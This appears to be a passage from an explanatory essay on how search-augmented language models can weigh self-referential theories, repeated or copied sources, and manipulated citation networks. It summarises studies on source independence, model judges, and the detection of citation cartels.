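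In postdiction, people infer a hidden cause only after they have seen its supposed effects. Freud held that whether someone fell ill depended on the amount of libido, but admitted that he could estimate this amount only after the illness had appeared. Similarly, a water diviner told the magician James Randi that he didn't count his failures because his powers had not been working at the time.

Conspiracy thinking turns contrary evidence into support, since a successful cover-up would produce that evidence. It can also explain away critics. Freud argued that people rejected psychoanalysis because of their repressed wishes. Boudry classes this as a defense mechanism, because Freud's theory predicts such resistance. Missing evidence is not always a bad sign, however. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) points out that an investigator early in a case should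 not give up just because proof has yet to turn up, and that no clear line marks where reasonable suspicion ends.

Other defenders dispute what counts as a valid test. Some advocates of alternative medicine, for example, say every patient is radically unique, so a trial that compares groups of patients cannot test their treatment.

Finally, some theories have invisible escape clauses. Some parapsychologists say that sceptics' presence suppresses psychic powers, and some believers in Bigfoot suggest that it escapes into another dimension. Boudry observes that the parapsychologists' excuses predict the same results we would expect if the powers did not exist.

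A prediction is much weaker evidence when its failures can be excused, as the table of likelihood ratios shows. Suppose F's author can explain away nine out of ten failures and count them as passes. The chance of a "pass" rises from 90% to 99% if the theory is true, but from 1% to about 90% if it is false. The ratio drops from 90 to 1.1, so the prediction is now weaker evidence than consistency was before the chatbots.

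Where a search system should look for a protection depends on whether it is a strategy or a mechanism. A strategy usually appears in later papers, after something has gone wrong, so comparing dated versions may reveal it, whereas a mechanism may be in the first paper. Boudry acknowledges that the two are often hard to distinguish, because a rescue can gradually become part of the theory. He also argues that believers need not be protecting the theory deliberately, so finding a protection is not evidence of fraud.

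### Questions a model can ask

Boudry meant his five types as a description, not a test, but they suggest two questions that a model could try to answer from any theory's documents: what result would count against the theory, and which outsiders could observe that result? The table gives a more specific question for each type and the kind of answer that should lower a model's trust in F.

| Type | Question | Worrying answer (invented) |
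|---|---|---|
| Moving targets | Did the meaning of a key term change after a failure? | Drift was a change in speed in paper 3 and a change in "informational speed" by paper 19 |
| Postdiction | Can anyone detect the cause before seeing the effect? | Drift occurs only in "receptive" detectors, and a detector is receptive if it shows drift |
| Conspiracy thinking | Does the author treat criticism or missing data as support? | Physicists ignore drift because they have careers to protect |
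| Changed rules | If the author rejects the field's usual tests, is there another that outsiders could run? | Each drift event is unique, so statistics do not apply |
| Escape clauses | Did the author list the acceptable excuses before the test? | Background noise must have hidden the drift |

H's documents, by contrast, might name a quantity, the range in which it should fall and an instrument that many laboratories own.

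It can be reasonable to defend a theory against data that seem to contradict it. Bárdos and Tuboly retell a case that the philosopher Imre Lakatos made famous. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but it was never found. Both proposals were meant to save Newton's theory, but they also gave astronomers something to look for, which the excuse about noise in F's detectors does not.

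A model should not rely too heavily on the answers it finds in the text, because F's author could ask a chatbot to add a section called "Falsification criteria" to every paper. In an analysis that Bárdos and Tuboly summarise, Kirsten Walsh separates three demands in Popper's work: a theory must make predictions that could fail, its supporters must be willing to test those predictions and give up the theory if they fail, and a theory that has survived many tests deserves preference over one that has not. A new section in a paper meets only the first demand. The other two depend on what people did, and the best evidence of that will often come from someone other than the author.

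### Why philosophers doubt any single test

Popper wanted one criterion to separate empirical science from everything else, and he chose falsifiability, the possibility that an observation could prove a theory wrong. Finding such a criterion is known as the demarcation problem, and most philosophers now doubt that any single criterion can solve it. Larry Laudan argued in 1983 that falsifiability is too broad, since flat-Earthers make testable claims and would qualify as scientists. Thomas Kuhn also pointed out that astrology was testable, since astrologers had made many definite predictions that failed. Requiring falsifiability of all science would also exclude mathematics, though Popper never meant it to apply there.

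Being systematic does not work as a criterion either. F is systematic, but Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, found that homeopathy, creation science and climate change denial are all highly systematic too. Between them they have peer-reviewed journals, textbooks and conferences, and their advocates collect evidence and build arguments from it.

Laudan concluded that philosophers should drop the word "pseudoscience". In a 1997 survey of 176 members of the Philosophy of Science Association, 89% said that science has no universal demarcation criterion. Yet scientists and philosophers largely agree about particular cases such as astrology and homeopathy, which Sven Ove Hansson calls the puzzle of demarcation.

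More recent work tends to combine several criteria. Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci (2014), in *What makes weird beliefs thrive?*, reject what they call the "silver bullet" approach to definitions and examine how beliefs spread. At their best, scientific institutions favor ideas that survive evidence and criticism from rivals, while a pseudoscience can spread by appealing to intuition and looking like science. *A contextualist solution to the demarcation problem* also doubts that anyone can pinpoint the defining features of science, but sees progress since Laudan in mapping what lies on each side of the line.

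Graded signals are still useful despite these doubts because they don't have to define science. Laudan was arguing against the idea that all sciences share a feature that nothing else has. A likelihood ratio only requires a feature to be more common among true theories than false ones, and it already accounts for exceptions. For example, string theory has had very little experimental testing, which is a reason to have less confidence in it but not to class it with astrology.

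But a system can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signals only if the signals are independent given whether the theory is true. A single chatbot session could have produced F's consistent definitions, tidy notation and section on falsification, so they may not be three separate points in its favour.

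## Counting independent sources instead of documents

When a news agency makes a mistake and forty newspapers print its story, the forty reports have only one source. Journalists call this circular reporting, and newsrooms that require two sources for a fact do not count the reprints. A source is independent if its information was obtained or checked separately from the others, whatever its wording or place of publication. A search-augmented model that finds thirty papers on tessic drift has to make the same distinction, because the number of search results doesn't show how many times anyone has checked the claim.

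### The effective number of sources

Witnesses who have conferred add almost nothing to one another's testimony, but most documents are neither exact copies nor fully independent. A formula from survey research covers the cases in between. If n reports are equally reliable, and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of r, together they are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reports. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the reports count in full. If the reports always err together, r is 1 and they count as one.

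The formula comes from the variance of an average. Suppose n reports estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance of v. If the reports are independent, their errors partly cancel, and the average has a variance of v/n. Shared errors do not cancel, so with correlation r the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is how many independent reports would give an equally precise average. The statistician Leslie Kish described this in 1965 for surveys that interview people in clusters, such as several members of one household. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler later derived the same expression for dependent sources of information.

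F has 30 documents by one author. With r = 0.9, they count as 30/27.1, or about 1.1 independent sources. H has citations from 6 unconnected groups, which may share some textbooks and methods, so r = 0.1 is a reasonable guess. They count as 6/1.5, or 4 independent sources, if each group actually assessed H before citing it.

These values of r are invented, but F's result hardly depends on them. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, so at r = 0.9 a thousand papers would count as no more than 1.11 independent sources. At r = 0.7, F's papers would count as 1.4. H's result is more sensitive, ranging from 6 if the groups have nothing in common to 2.4 if r is 0.3.

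The effective number can also replace the number of reports in a likelihood-ratio calculation. If each independent report doubles the odds of a claim, F's thirty papers together multiply those odds by only about 2.2.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives r a more concrete meaning. (In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many.) In Bara's model, a source contains some error, and each report on it adds a reading error. The correlation r is the share of a report's error variance that comes from the source. Adding more reports averages out the reading errors but doesn't reduce the source's error. For F, r = 0.9 means that nine-tenths of the error variance comes from mistakes that the author repeats in every paper.

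The formula assumes that all reports are equally reliable, every pair is equally correlated, and errors are normally distributed. Real collections often don't meet these assumptions. One workaround is to group documents by origin, apply the formula within each group, and add up the results. This works only if the groups are independent.

Bara also tested what happens when a system ignores r. A small language model read a memo about an invented company up to 32 times and estimated the company's revenue each time. A program then combined the estimates into a range that was supposed to contain the true figure 95% of the time. When the program treated the estimates as independent, the range contained the true figure 94% of the time with one estimate but only 26% with 32. When the same program combined 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, the range contained the true figure 93% of the time.

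Telling the program that the estimates came from one memo kept the figure at 85% or higher. Most of the remaining gap arose because the model tended to misread a given memo the same way each time. Several AI-written summaries of one paper may therefore share the summariser's mistakes as well as the author's.

### Repetition and the type of source

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open-weight models choose between conflicting sources. Each question came with two tables that described an invented person, building or event and differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers credited each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual, so the models could not have learned about the facts or the sources in training. They measured how much these labels changed the probability of each answer, and showed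 the tables in both orders because models often favor one position.

All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one without. Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 models ranked both types of institution above both types of individual. Models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. None of the institutions had a record of being right, so an official-sounding name was enough to gain weight. Schuster and colleagues did not test research papers, but F's author might gain some credibility by publishing as an "institute".

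Repetition reversed the models' ranking of the sources. When the researchers showed the government's table once and a conflicting table twice, each time credited to a different social media user, all 13 models favored the social media version, with an average shift of about 34 percentage points. When both users' names appeared above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favored the government. When the same user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30 points. The models were responding mostly to repeated text, and much less to the number of people behind it.

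An instruction to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained one of the smaller models, Gemma 3 4B, to disregard repetition. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher, T, and trained a second copy, S, to minimise

0.2 × D(T(plain), S(plain)) + 0.8 × D(T(plain), S(repeated))

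where D measures the difference between two sets of answer probabilities, "plain" is a question with each table shown once, and "repeated" is the same question with one table duplicated. The first term preserves the model's original preferences. The second trains it to answer the repeated version as the teacher answered the plain one.

Together with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source competed with an unnamed one, and it kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. The method also worked on types of source that were not in the training. However, the models had to pick an answer without step-by-step reasoning, and the repeated tables were identical. The researchers acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked just as well in this setting. That would not work on F's papers, which all have different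 text.

### Copies, rewrites and collusion

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) studied language models as judges deciding whether to accept a claim. The main test used 80 false claims about invented people, reported by invented news outlets. A judge saw one report of a claim, three identical copies from different outlets, or three reports in different words. In another version, a note explained that the three copies were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

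| Judge | 1 report | 3 copies | 3 copies with the note | 3 different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of false claims that a judge accepted. The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since they had no way to tell which were true. The table therefore shows how persuasive the reports were. Copies had a very large effect on the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any single report, and the increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant.

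The note should have brought acceptance back to the level for one report. It had no effect on the small models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted 64% of false claims after a single report with no note, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim. It also accepted every claim that arrived in three different wordings, which is closer to what F's papers would look like. Google has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

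Metales and colleagues then tried removing the copies before the judge saw them. Their software linked near-identical articles into "chains" and showed the judge only the earliest report in each chain. They tested this on a simulated news stream in which every false claim had one original report and ten copies.

| Judge | False claims accepted, all reports shown | False claims accepted, one report per chain | Change in true claims accepted |
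|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | −4.2 points |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | −1.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | −0.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | −1.2 points |

The small loss of true claims makes sense, because repetition had helped persuade the judges of those too. A simpler rule, which used no judge and accepted any claim with two separate chains, let in 57% of the copied false claims, because missing one copy out of ten was enough for the software to count a second source. It also rejected half of the true claims because they came from a single source. The same rule would reject the result of H's prediction, which only one laboratory has tested.

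The method depends on finding the copies. The software compared five-word sequences and caught 92% of lightly edited reprints. But when three language models each reworded 200 articles, it linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals. Showing one report per chain therefore made no difference for these rewrites, and phi4 accepted 67% of the reworded false claims either way.

A second test, which compared names, dates, numbers and quotations instead of wording, did much better. The software treated the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these items were new. This caught 81 to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. In a trial that inserted the claims into real news articles, the test cut phi4's acceptance of reworded false claims from 67% to 14%, but also lowered its acceptance of true claims by 2.4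 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of the false claims fell from 62% to 9%, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. When the rewriting model added invented details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims.

This second test recognised only 17% of articles that journalists had based on the same wire story or press release, because the journalists had added names and figures of their own. It would probably miss F's papers too, because each one adds new equations and numbers.

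Collusion remains unsolved. When two outlets agreed on a false claim without copying each other's text, phi4 accepted the claim 62% of the time before filtering and 61% after. Llama 3.2 accepted it 30% of the time in both cases.

A self-referential framework resembles rewrites and collusion more than reprinted news. F's author writes each paper afresh, perhaps with a chatbot's help, and all 20 of F's outside citations come from contributors to the same doubtful journal. Those contributors could be promoting one another's work without copying a sentence. But the author's name is on all thirty of F's papers, so a system that reads bylines could group them without comparing their text.

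Bara proves that no method can always recover a claim's origin from the text of the reports. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two identical reports say it is true, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. The claim has a 70% chance of being true if the second report is a copy of the first, and about an 84% chance if it is independent. The text is the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the text cannot give the right answer for both.

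Bara also tested a program that groups reports by the similarity of their explanations. Each test used four reports. Rewording the explanations changed the number of groups the program found by about 1.4 on average. Raising the true number of sources from one to four changed it by only 0.04.

### What counting each source once throws away

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows that telling a model to count each source exactly once, so that copies don't mislead it, can make a good model worse. Two reports from the same source may contain different evidence. For example, a laboratory that repeats its own experiment may repeat some of its errors, but the second run still adds some evidence.

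To measure this, the researchers built small puzzles for which they could calculate the correct probability exactly. Each puzzle had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, and each source issued three reports. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between reports from the same source from 0 to 1 and told the models how the puzzle worked, including that correlation.

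The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide. The last column uses the exact weights, for a claim that starts at 50% probability.

| Correlation | Exact worth, in independent reports | Worth by the formula n_eff | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 65% |

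Counting the source once always gives 65%, which is correct only in the last row. The table also shows that the formula is only approximate for yes-or-no claims. It assumes normally distributed errors, so it slightly overstates the value of partly dependent reports.

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 of these puzzles to four current models. Without any special instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly every puzzle. When told to use only the earliest report from each source, both followed the instruction perfectly, but their answers got worse. The instruction did no harm when the reports were fully dependent, but when they were independent, the average squared error rose from almost nothing to 0.044, a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

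The weaker models reacted differently. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight, so the instruction hurt it when dependence was low and helped when it was high. GPT-6 Luna tended to stay close to the starting probability. The instruction improved Luna's answers when the reports were independent, even though Luna mostly failed to follow the rule. A milder note, saying that copies add nothing while other reports from the same source may add something, did almost no harm to any of the four models.

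The stronger models could therefore do the arithmetic when they had all the numbers. In a follow-up, the researchers described the dependence only in words and withheld some of the other numbers. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 with full information. A search system usually has even less information, because web pages do not state how correlated they are. Counting the author once is nearly right for F, since the thirty papers contain no new measurements, but it would discard evidence from an author who publishes several real experiments.

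### When redundant documents make little difference

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, by Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers asked four small models 1,900 questions about invented events and gave them one to five documents that supported each answer. Some sets were exact copies of one document, some were paraphrases of it, and others were documents of different genres, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry.

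Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five copies and 71.6% with five paraphrases, but 87.8% with five documents of different genres. The improvement persisted when the researchers removed documents that stated the answer in nearly the same words, so a document with a more explicit answer was not the only cause.

The results are compatible with the earlier experiments because the tasks differed. Ross and colleagues measured how well a model finds a fact in its sources. They gave the models no conflicting claims and counted an answer as correct if it matched the documents. The experiments on source preference and news copies measured which claim a model chooses or whether it accepts one at all. A second copy changes little once a model has found the only available answer, but repetition can have more effect when another source disagrees or the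 model can reject the claim.

The same could happen with F. If a user asks what tessic drift is, one paper may be enough for a model to give the author's definition, and the other 29 would add little. The extra papers could matter much more if the user asks whether tessic drift is real and the search also finds a review of the established measurements.

Ross and colleagues recommend that search systems select diverse documents. That is good advice for finding facts, but documents in different genres can come from the same source. F's author could publish a paper, a blog post and an encyclopedia-style page about the same idea, and a system that rewards different genres might select all three. Writing in an encyclopedia style could also make the system more likely to accept the idea. In the experiment, encyclopedia-style documents led to correct answers 80% of the time and social media posts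 53%, although all of them supported the correct answer.

### Tracing where the evidence came from

A system cannot determine a document's origin from its text alone, so it has to look for other signs. Metales and colleagues suggest those journalists use, such as agency credits, the ownership of outlets, the timing of publication, and shared errors or quotations. Research papers contain similar clues.

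| What documents may share | Where to look | What a system might find in F (invented) | How the clue could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Bylines, author identifiers, acknowledgements | One author on all 30 papers | One person can use several names |
| Data | Dataset identifiers, instruments, code | Every graph comes from the same simulation | Two teams can check different things in one dataset |
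| Terminology | First use of a coined term, repeated definitions and mistakes | "Tessic drift" always leads back to the first paper | Anyone who tests a theory has to use its terms |
| Funding | Funding and conflict-of-interest statements | No funder listed | A large public funder may support rival groups |
| Citation ancestry | The references behind each claim, followed back to the first evidence | The trail ends at the author's simulation | Authors can leave out what they relied on |

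Shared authors and shared data are the most direct evidence that documents depend on one another. Shared terminology is useful for finding related documents but is a poor reason to discount them. The laboratory that tested H's prediction took the idea and the vocabulary from H's authors, but it made its own measurements. Its result is an independent check because only the evidence has to be independent, not the idea. A system that grouped documents by vocabulary would wrongly group the result with H's papers.

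It therefore makes sense to trace individual claims instead of whole documents. In *Grading the Narrators* (2026), Raja proposes a way to do this, adapted from the methods Muslim scholars developed for judging reports about the Prophet Muhammad. The system records a chain for each claim, listing every source, program and model that passed it on. A chain is generally only as trustworthy as its weakest link, and a missing link limits the claim to a low grade. Separate chains can raise the grade only if they share no links and at least one is reasonably reliable. The increase is capped, so many weak chains cannot make a claim look well established.

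Read literally, the rule about common links would stop two documents from supporting each other if the same language model had summarised both. That is strict, but Bara measured shared reading errors, which give some reason for it.

Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, with some faults deliberately added. The system blocked every claim that had passed through a source it had already rejected. But its basic method for checking content could not evaluate most of the text, and it never approved more than 4.8% of the claims for use. Raja does not cover collusion.

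Even a complete record of known links cannot prove independence. Bara points out that separate datasets may describe the same population, and separate instruments may pick up the same background noise. People who benefit from looking independent may also hide their connections. A system that finds no link between two sources should treat r as unknown and try a few plausible values before it relies on their agreement.

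Tracing citations can still settle the easier cases. The Cureus article that mentioned bixonimania cited one of the fake preprints for the disease, so it was not a second independent source.

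## What citation networks reveal about self-promotion

Tracing a claim back through its references is slow, so a system can also count a framework's citations in bulk and compare the pattern with that of ordinary research. Citation networks don't record why one paper cites another, so they can show that a body of work relies on itself but not that anyone meant to inflate it.

### The measures for F and H

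An author's self-citation rate is the fraction of their references that go to their own work. It doesn't count references between collaborators, so two people who write separately and cite only each other both have a rate of zero. The internal share includes these references because it is the fraction that go to any of the framework's own documents. F's papers contain 900 references, 360 of them internal, so its internal share is 40%. For H it is 30 out of 300, or 10%.

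The internal share can also describe the citations a framework receives. F receives 360 citations from its own papers and 20 from outside, so about 95% (360/380) are internal. H receives 30 from its own papers and 10 from outside, so 75% are internal.

Density is the number of internal citations divided by the number possible. A paper can normally cite only earlier papers, so F's 30 papers could contain at most 435 internal citations (30 × 29 / 2), and H's 10 papers could contain at most 45. If no paper lists the same reference twice, F's density is 83% and H's is 67%.

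Reciprocity is the fraction of citation links that go in both directions. It is close to zero between papers, because an earlier paper can rarely cite a later one, but it can be informative between authors or journals. In F's case, a system could check whether the author cites the journal contributors who supplied the 20 outside citations.

Density means more when we compare it with a baseline. Suppose a database contains M citations, and a framework makes R references and receives C citations. If references went to papers at random, in proportion to how often each paper is cited, the expected number of internal citations would be

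R × C / M

In a database of a million citations, F's expected number of internal citations is 900 × 380 / 1,000,000 = 0.34. It has 360, about 1,050 times as many. H's expected number is 0.012, and it has 30, which is 2,500 times as many. H looks worse than F because the ratio equals the internal share of a framework's references multiplied by the total citations in the database and divided by the citations the framework has received, and H has received very few. A new framework can therefore get an alarming score just because few people have cited it yet.

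The last measure is the number of unconnected outside groups that cite the framework.

| Measure | F | H |
|---|---|---|
| Internal share of references | 40% | 10% |
| Internal share of citations received | 95% | 75% |
| Density | 83% | 67% |
| Internal citations compared with random expectation | 1,050 times | 2,500 times |
| Unconnected outside groups | 1 | 6 |

The internal share of citations received barely separates the two frameworks. Both shares are high, as they would be for almost any new line of work, and the gap could easily close. If the same journal contributors cited F another 100 times, its share would fall to 360/480, or 75%, the same as H's, even though F would still have only one outside group citing it.

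The internal share of references separates them better, but the author controls it completely. F's author could have a chatbot add 90 references to ordinary physics papers in each document, which would lower the share from 40% to 10%. The number of outside groups is harder to change because it depends on what other people do.

A practical test of whether groups are unconnected would look for direct ties between them, such as recent joint papers or a shared employer. It would also have to include ties through a small journal, since F's outside supporters may never have written a paper together. Requiring that no chain of co-authors links the groups would be too strict. *Who is the best connected scientist?* examined several scientific databases and found that in most of them 80 to 90% of scientists belonged to a single network of co-authors.

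Citations from six groups show that outsiders have noticed H. Some of these groups may have cited it only to disagree, so a system still has to read the citing passages to find out whether anyone tested the theory.

### How CIDRE finds unusual groups of journals

Researchers in the same field cite one another heavily, so a method that looks only for dense clusters of citations will mostly find ordinary fields. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) presents an algorithm called CIDRE ("citation donors and recipients") that first subtracts the citations a field would normally produce.

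CIDRE was designed to find journals that raise one another's impact factors. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in a given year. CIDRE therefore counts only citations to papers from those two years. It works in four steps.

1. It sorts journals into communities according to whom they cite, which roughly reproduces research fields.
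2. It calculates how many citations each journal should give each other journal, given the sizes of both journals and the usual traffic between their communities.
3. It keeps only the links that are far above this expectation.
4. It repeatedly removes journals that neither give nor receive a large enough share of their citations through these links. The connected clusters that remain are the suspicious groups.

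For the second step, the expected number of citations from journal A to journal B is

(a × b × L) / (S × T)

where a is the number of citations A gives, b is the number B receives, L is the number that go from A's community to B's, S is the total A's community gives, and T is the total B's community receives. Suppose a = 400, b = 500, L = 40,000, S = 100,000 and T = 80,000. The expected number is 1. If A actually cites B 100 times, a statistical test will find that chance almost never produces such a count. CIDRE also checks that more than half of all A's citations to B, whatever the age of the cited papers, go to the two years that affect the impact factor.

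In the fourth step, A's donor score is the fraction of its citations that are excessive and go to the group, which is 100/400, or 25%. B's recipient score is 100/500, or 20%. CIDRE removes a journal if both of its scores are below 15%, then recalculates the scores of the rest, because each removal can lower them. It keeps both A and B. CIDRE reports a cluster only if it contains at least 50 citations between different journals, so this pair would qualify.

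Kojaku and colleagues ran CIDRE on 48,821 journals and compared the results with suspensions from Journal Citation Reports, the annual publication that lists official impact factors. Its publisher had suspended 46 pairs of journals for excessive citations between them, and merging overlapping pairs gave 22 groups. CIDRE found 12 of these groups, 10 of them earlier than Journal Citation Reports did. Three standard methods for detecting communities found none, which supports subtracting a field's ordinary citations first. The groups CIDRE missed had far fewer citations in the data. In one case the database had left out two retracted papers, and CIDRE found the group once the researchers put them back.

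CIDRE also flagged 159 groups that had not been suspended, and some had harmless explanations. In one crystallography group, 94% of the citations from the two donor journals to the recipient went to a single paper describing a widely used program, because the donor journals required users of the program to cite it. In another group, all the citations came from a literature journal's annual bibliography, a 42-page article with 40 pages of references. Kojaku and colleagues warn against using CIDRE for automated decisions. Even a suspension is not a finding of misconduct. Clarivate, which publishes Journal Citation Reports, told Retraction Watch (2024) that it does not "presume a motive or accuse these journals of wrongdoing".

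CIDRE did much worse in a later test on different data. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, ran it on open citation records, and it found none of the 15 journal pairs that Clarivate had named between 2018 and 2023. Some pairs were missing from the data, but two well-documented ones revealed a problem with the method. In each, a large journal gave many citations to a small one. The small journals had recipient scores of 83% and 32%, but the large journals had donor scores below 6% because they cited so many other journals too.

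In the example with A and B, if A gives 4,000 citations instead of 400, the expected number going to B rises to 10, and the 100 that B receives are still far too many. But A's donor score is now only 2.5%, so CIDRE removes A. It then removes B as well, because B no longer has excessive citations from the group. Lowering the donor cutoff to 1% did not help, because CIDRE then merged 3,056 journals into one group.

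Mohasel Arjomandi got better results by ignoring groups and looking only at recipients. This version flagged 10 of the 28 journals that Clarivate had listed for excessive citations from other journals, compared with 3.4% of journals overall. Larger journals were easier to flag, which explains some of the difference, but listed journals were still five times as likely to be flagged as unlisted journals of similar size. However, it flagged about 1,000 journals in total, most of which Clarivate has never listed.

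CIDRE would probably miss F. In a network of authors instead of journals, F's 360 internal citations would all be self-citations, which CIDRE excludes from its scores. That leaves 20 citations, fewer than the minimum of 50. CIDRE is better suited to finding the doubtful journal's contributors, if they cite one another often enough.

### The Composite Cartel Index

A "citation cartel" is a group whose members cite one another to raise their standing. *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs* (Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi, July 2026) proposes a Composite Cartel Index that ranks groups of papers by how suspicious they look. Unlike CIDRE, the index also considers the purpose of each citation.

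The researchers started with 500,000 computer science papers and 4.87 million citations between them. They used a language model to sort the citations in 205,897 pairs of citing and cited papers into six types, such as use of a method, criticism, general background and perfunctory mention. They then trained a smaller model on these labels and used it to classify more citations, bringing the total to 2.04 million. Finally, they divided the papers into communities with a standard algorithm and calculated six quantities for each community.

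| Ingredient | What it measures | Possible innocent cause of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Density | How many of the possible internal citations exist | A narrow speciality |
| Inflation | Internal citations compared with random expectation | A small community |
| Reciprocity | How many internal links go both ways | Groups that share drafts before publication |
| Superficiality | Share of internal citations that are background or perfunctory | Long introductions |
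| Assortativity | Whether papers tend to cite papers with a similar number of links | A speciality that outsiders rarely cite |
| PageRank drop | How much importance the papers lose when superficial citations count for less | Survey articles that people cite for background |

PageRank measures a paper's importance by giving more weight to citations from important papers. The researchers converted each of the index's six components to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a community differs from the average community, and then averaged the six z-scores to get the index.

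The top community had 1,079 papers and scored 1.86, while the runner-up had 22,125 papers and scored 0.44. The top community had 254 times as many internal citations as expected, and 64% of its typed internal citations were superficial. The first figure is less striking than it seems because inflation tends to be higher in small communities, as it was for H. The second is less striking because about 58% of all typed citations were superficial. Nearly all of these were background citations, which the researchers describe as "broad but substantively relevant context".

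The validation is also limited. Gupta and colleagues compared the full index with simpler versions and found that no single component reproduced its ranking. When they removed all the citations within the top five communities, 94.1% of papers stayed in the main network, compared with more than 99.9% when they removed the same number of citations at random. This shows that the index finds tightly connected communities on the edge of the network, but not that they are cartels, since an honest speciality could look the same and none of the tests used known cases of manipulation. A random ranking shared six of its top ten communities with the index, probably because there were few communities to rank.

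Gupta and colleagues present the index as a way to decide which communities a person should examine first. They do not claim that it identifies misconduct. For F, the citation types could even be misleading. When one of F's papers takes an equation from an earlier one, the model may well label the citation as use of a method, the type with the highest trust weight.

### Citation counts can be inflated

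Both methods assume that the citations in a database reflect real decisions by researchers, but people can fake citations and even buy them. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) created a fictional scientist whose Google Scholar profile reached 380 citations, all from the scientist's own AI-written papers. This made the scientist the 36th most cited person on the platform in the chosen research area. The researchers then bought 50 more citations for the profile. F's 380 citations match the total the profile reached through self-citation, so that total alone should not be taken as a sign of influence.

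Other studies found related patterns on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers. *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* (Al-Sinani and Mitchell, 2025) describes clusters of apparently AI-written papers that repeatedly cite the same people. Al-Sinani and Mitchell added one fake paper, and the citation counts of the papers it cited rose within a day. This was a single trial, and the effect may not have lasted. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 3,000 papers from suspicious accounts and found several authors who got more than half of their citations from groups of papers with identical reference lists.

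The people who benefit from fake citations are not necessarily responsible for them. In early 2026, researchers found a network of fake preprints that were rewritten versions of real papers, with invented authors and added references. According to The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, two of the researchers cited most often denied involvement and said they had asked for the preprints to be removed. Someone could also use fake citations to discredit a rival. A system should therefore discount suspicious citations without treating them as evidence against the person they cite.

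Fake citations also make the count of outside groups less reliable. F's author could buy citations from what appear to be six unconnected laboratories. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the shape of a network can never prove that someone paid for a citation. A group should count only if its members have a record that a system can verify elsewhere. An independent test of the theory is much better evidence than a mention in a reference list.

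### A real association that fails as a screen

A system could also look at the quality of the work a paper cites. Some tools already flag papers that cite retracted work, meaning work a journal has formally withdrawn. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) tested this signal on 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023. The study recorded which papers cited work already retracted by the end of January 2024, then checked which of the papers were retracted between February 2024 and October 2026.

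| | Retracted later | Not retracted by October 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites retracted work | 683 | 217,878 | 218,561 |
| Cites none | 3,640 | 10,273,649 | 10,277,289 |

Papers that cited retracted work were 8.8 times as likely to be retracted later. Part of this difference was due to the journals, since retractions often come in batches and papers in the same journal tend to cite one another. Among papers from the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were still about 3 times as high for those that cited retracted work. The length of the reference list did not explain the difference either.

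Citing retracted work is still a poor way to screen for papers that will be retracted. Among the 1,000 papers that cited the most retracted work, only 9 (0.9%) were later retracted, and 84% of the papers that were later retracted cited no retracted work at all.

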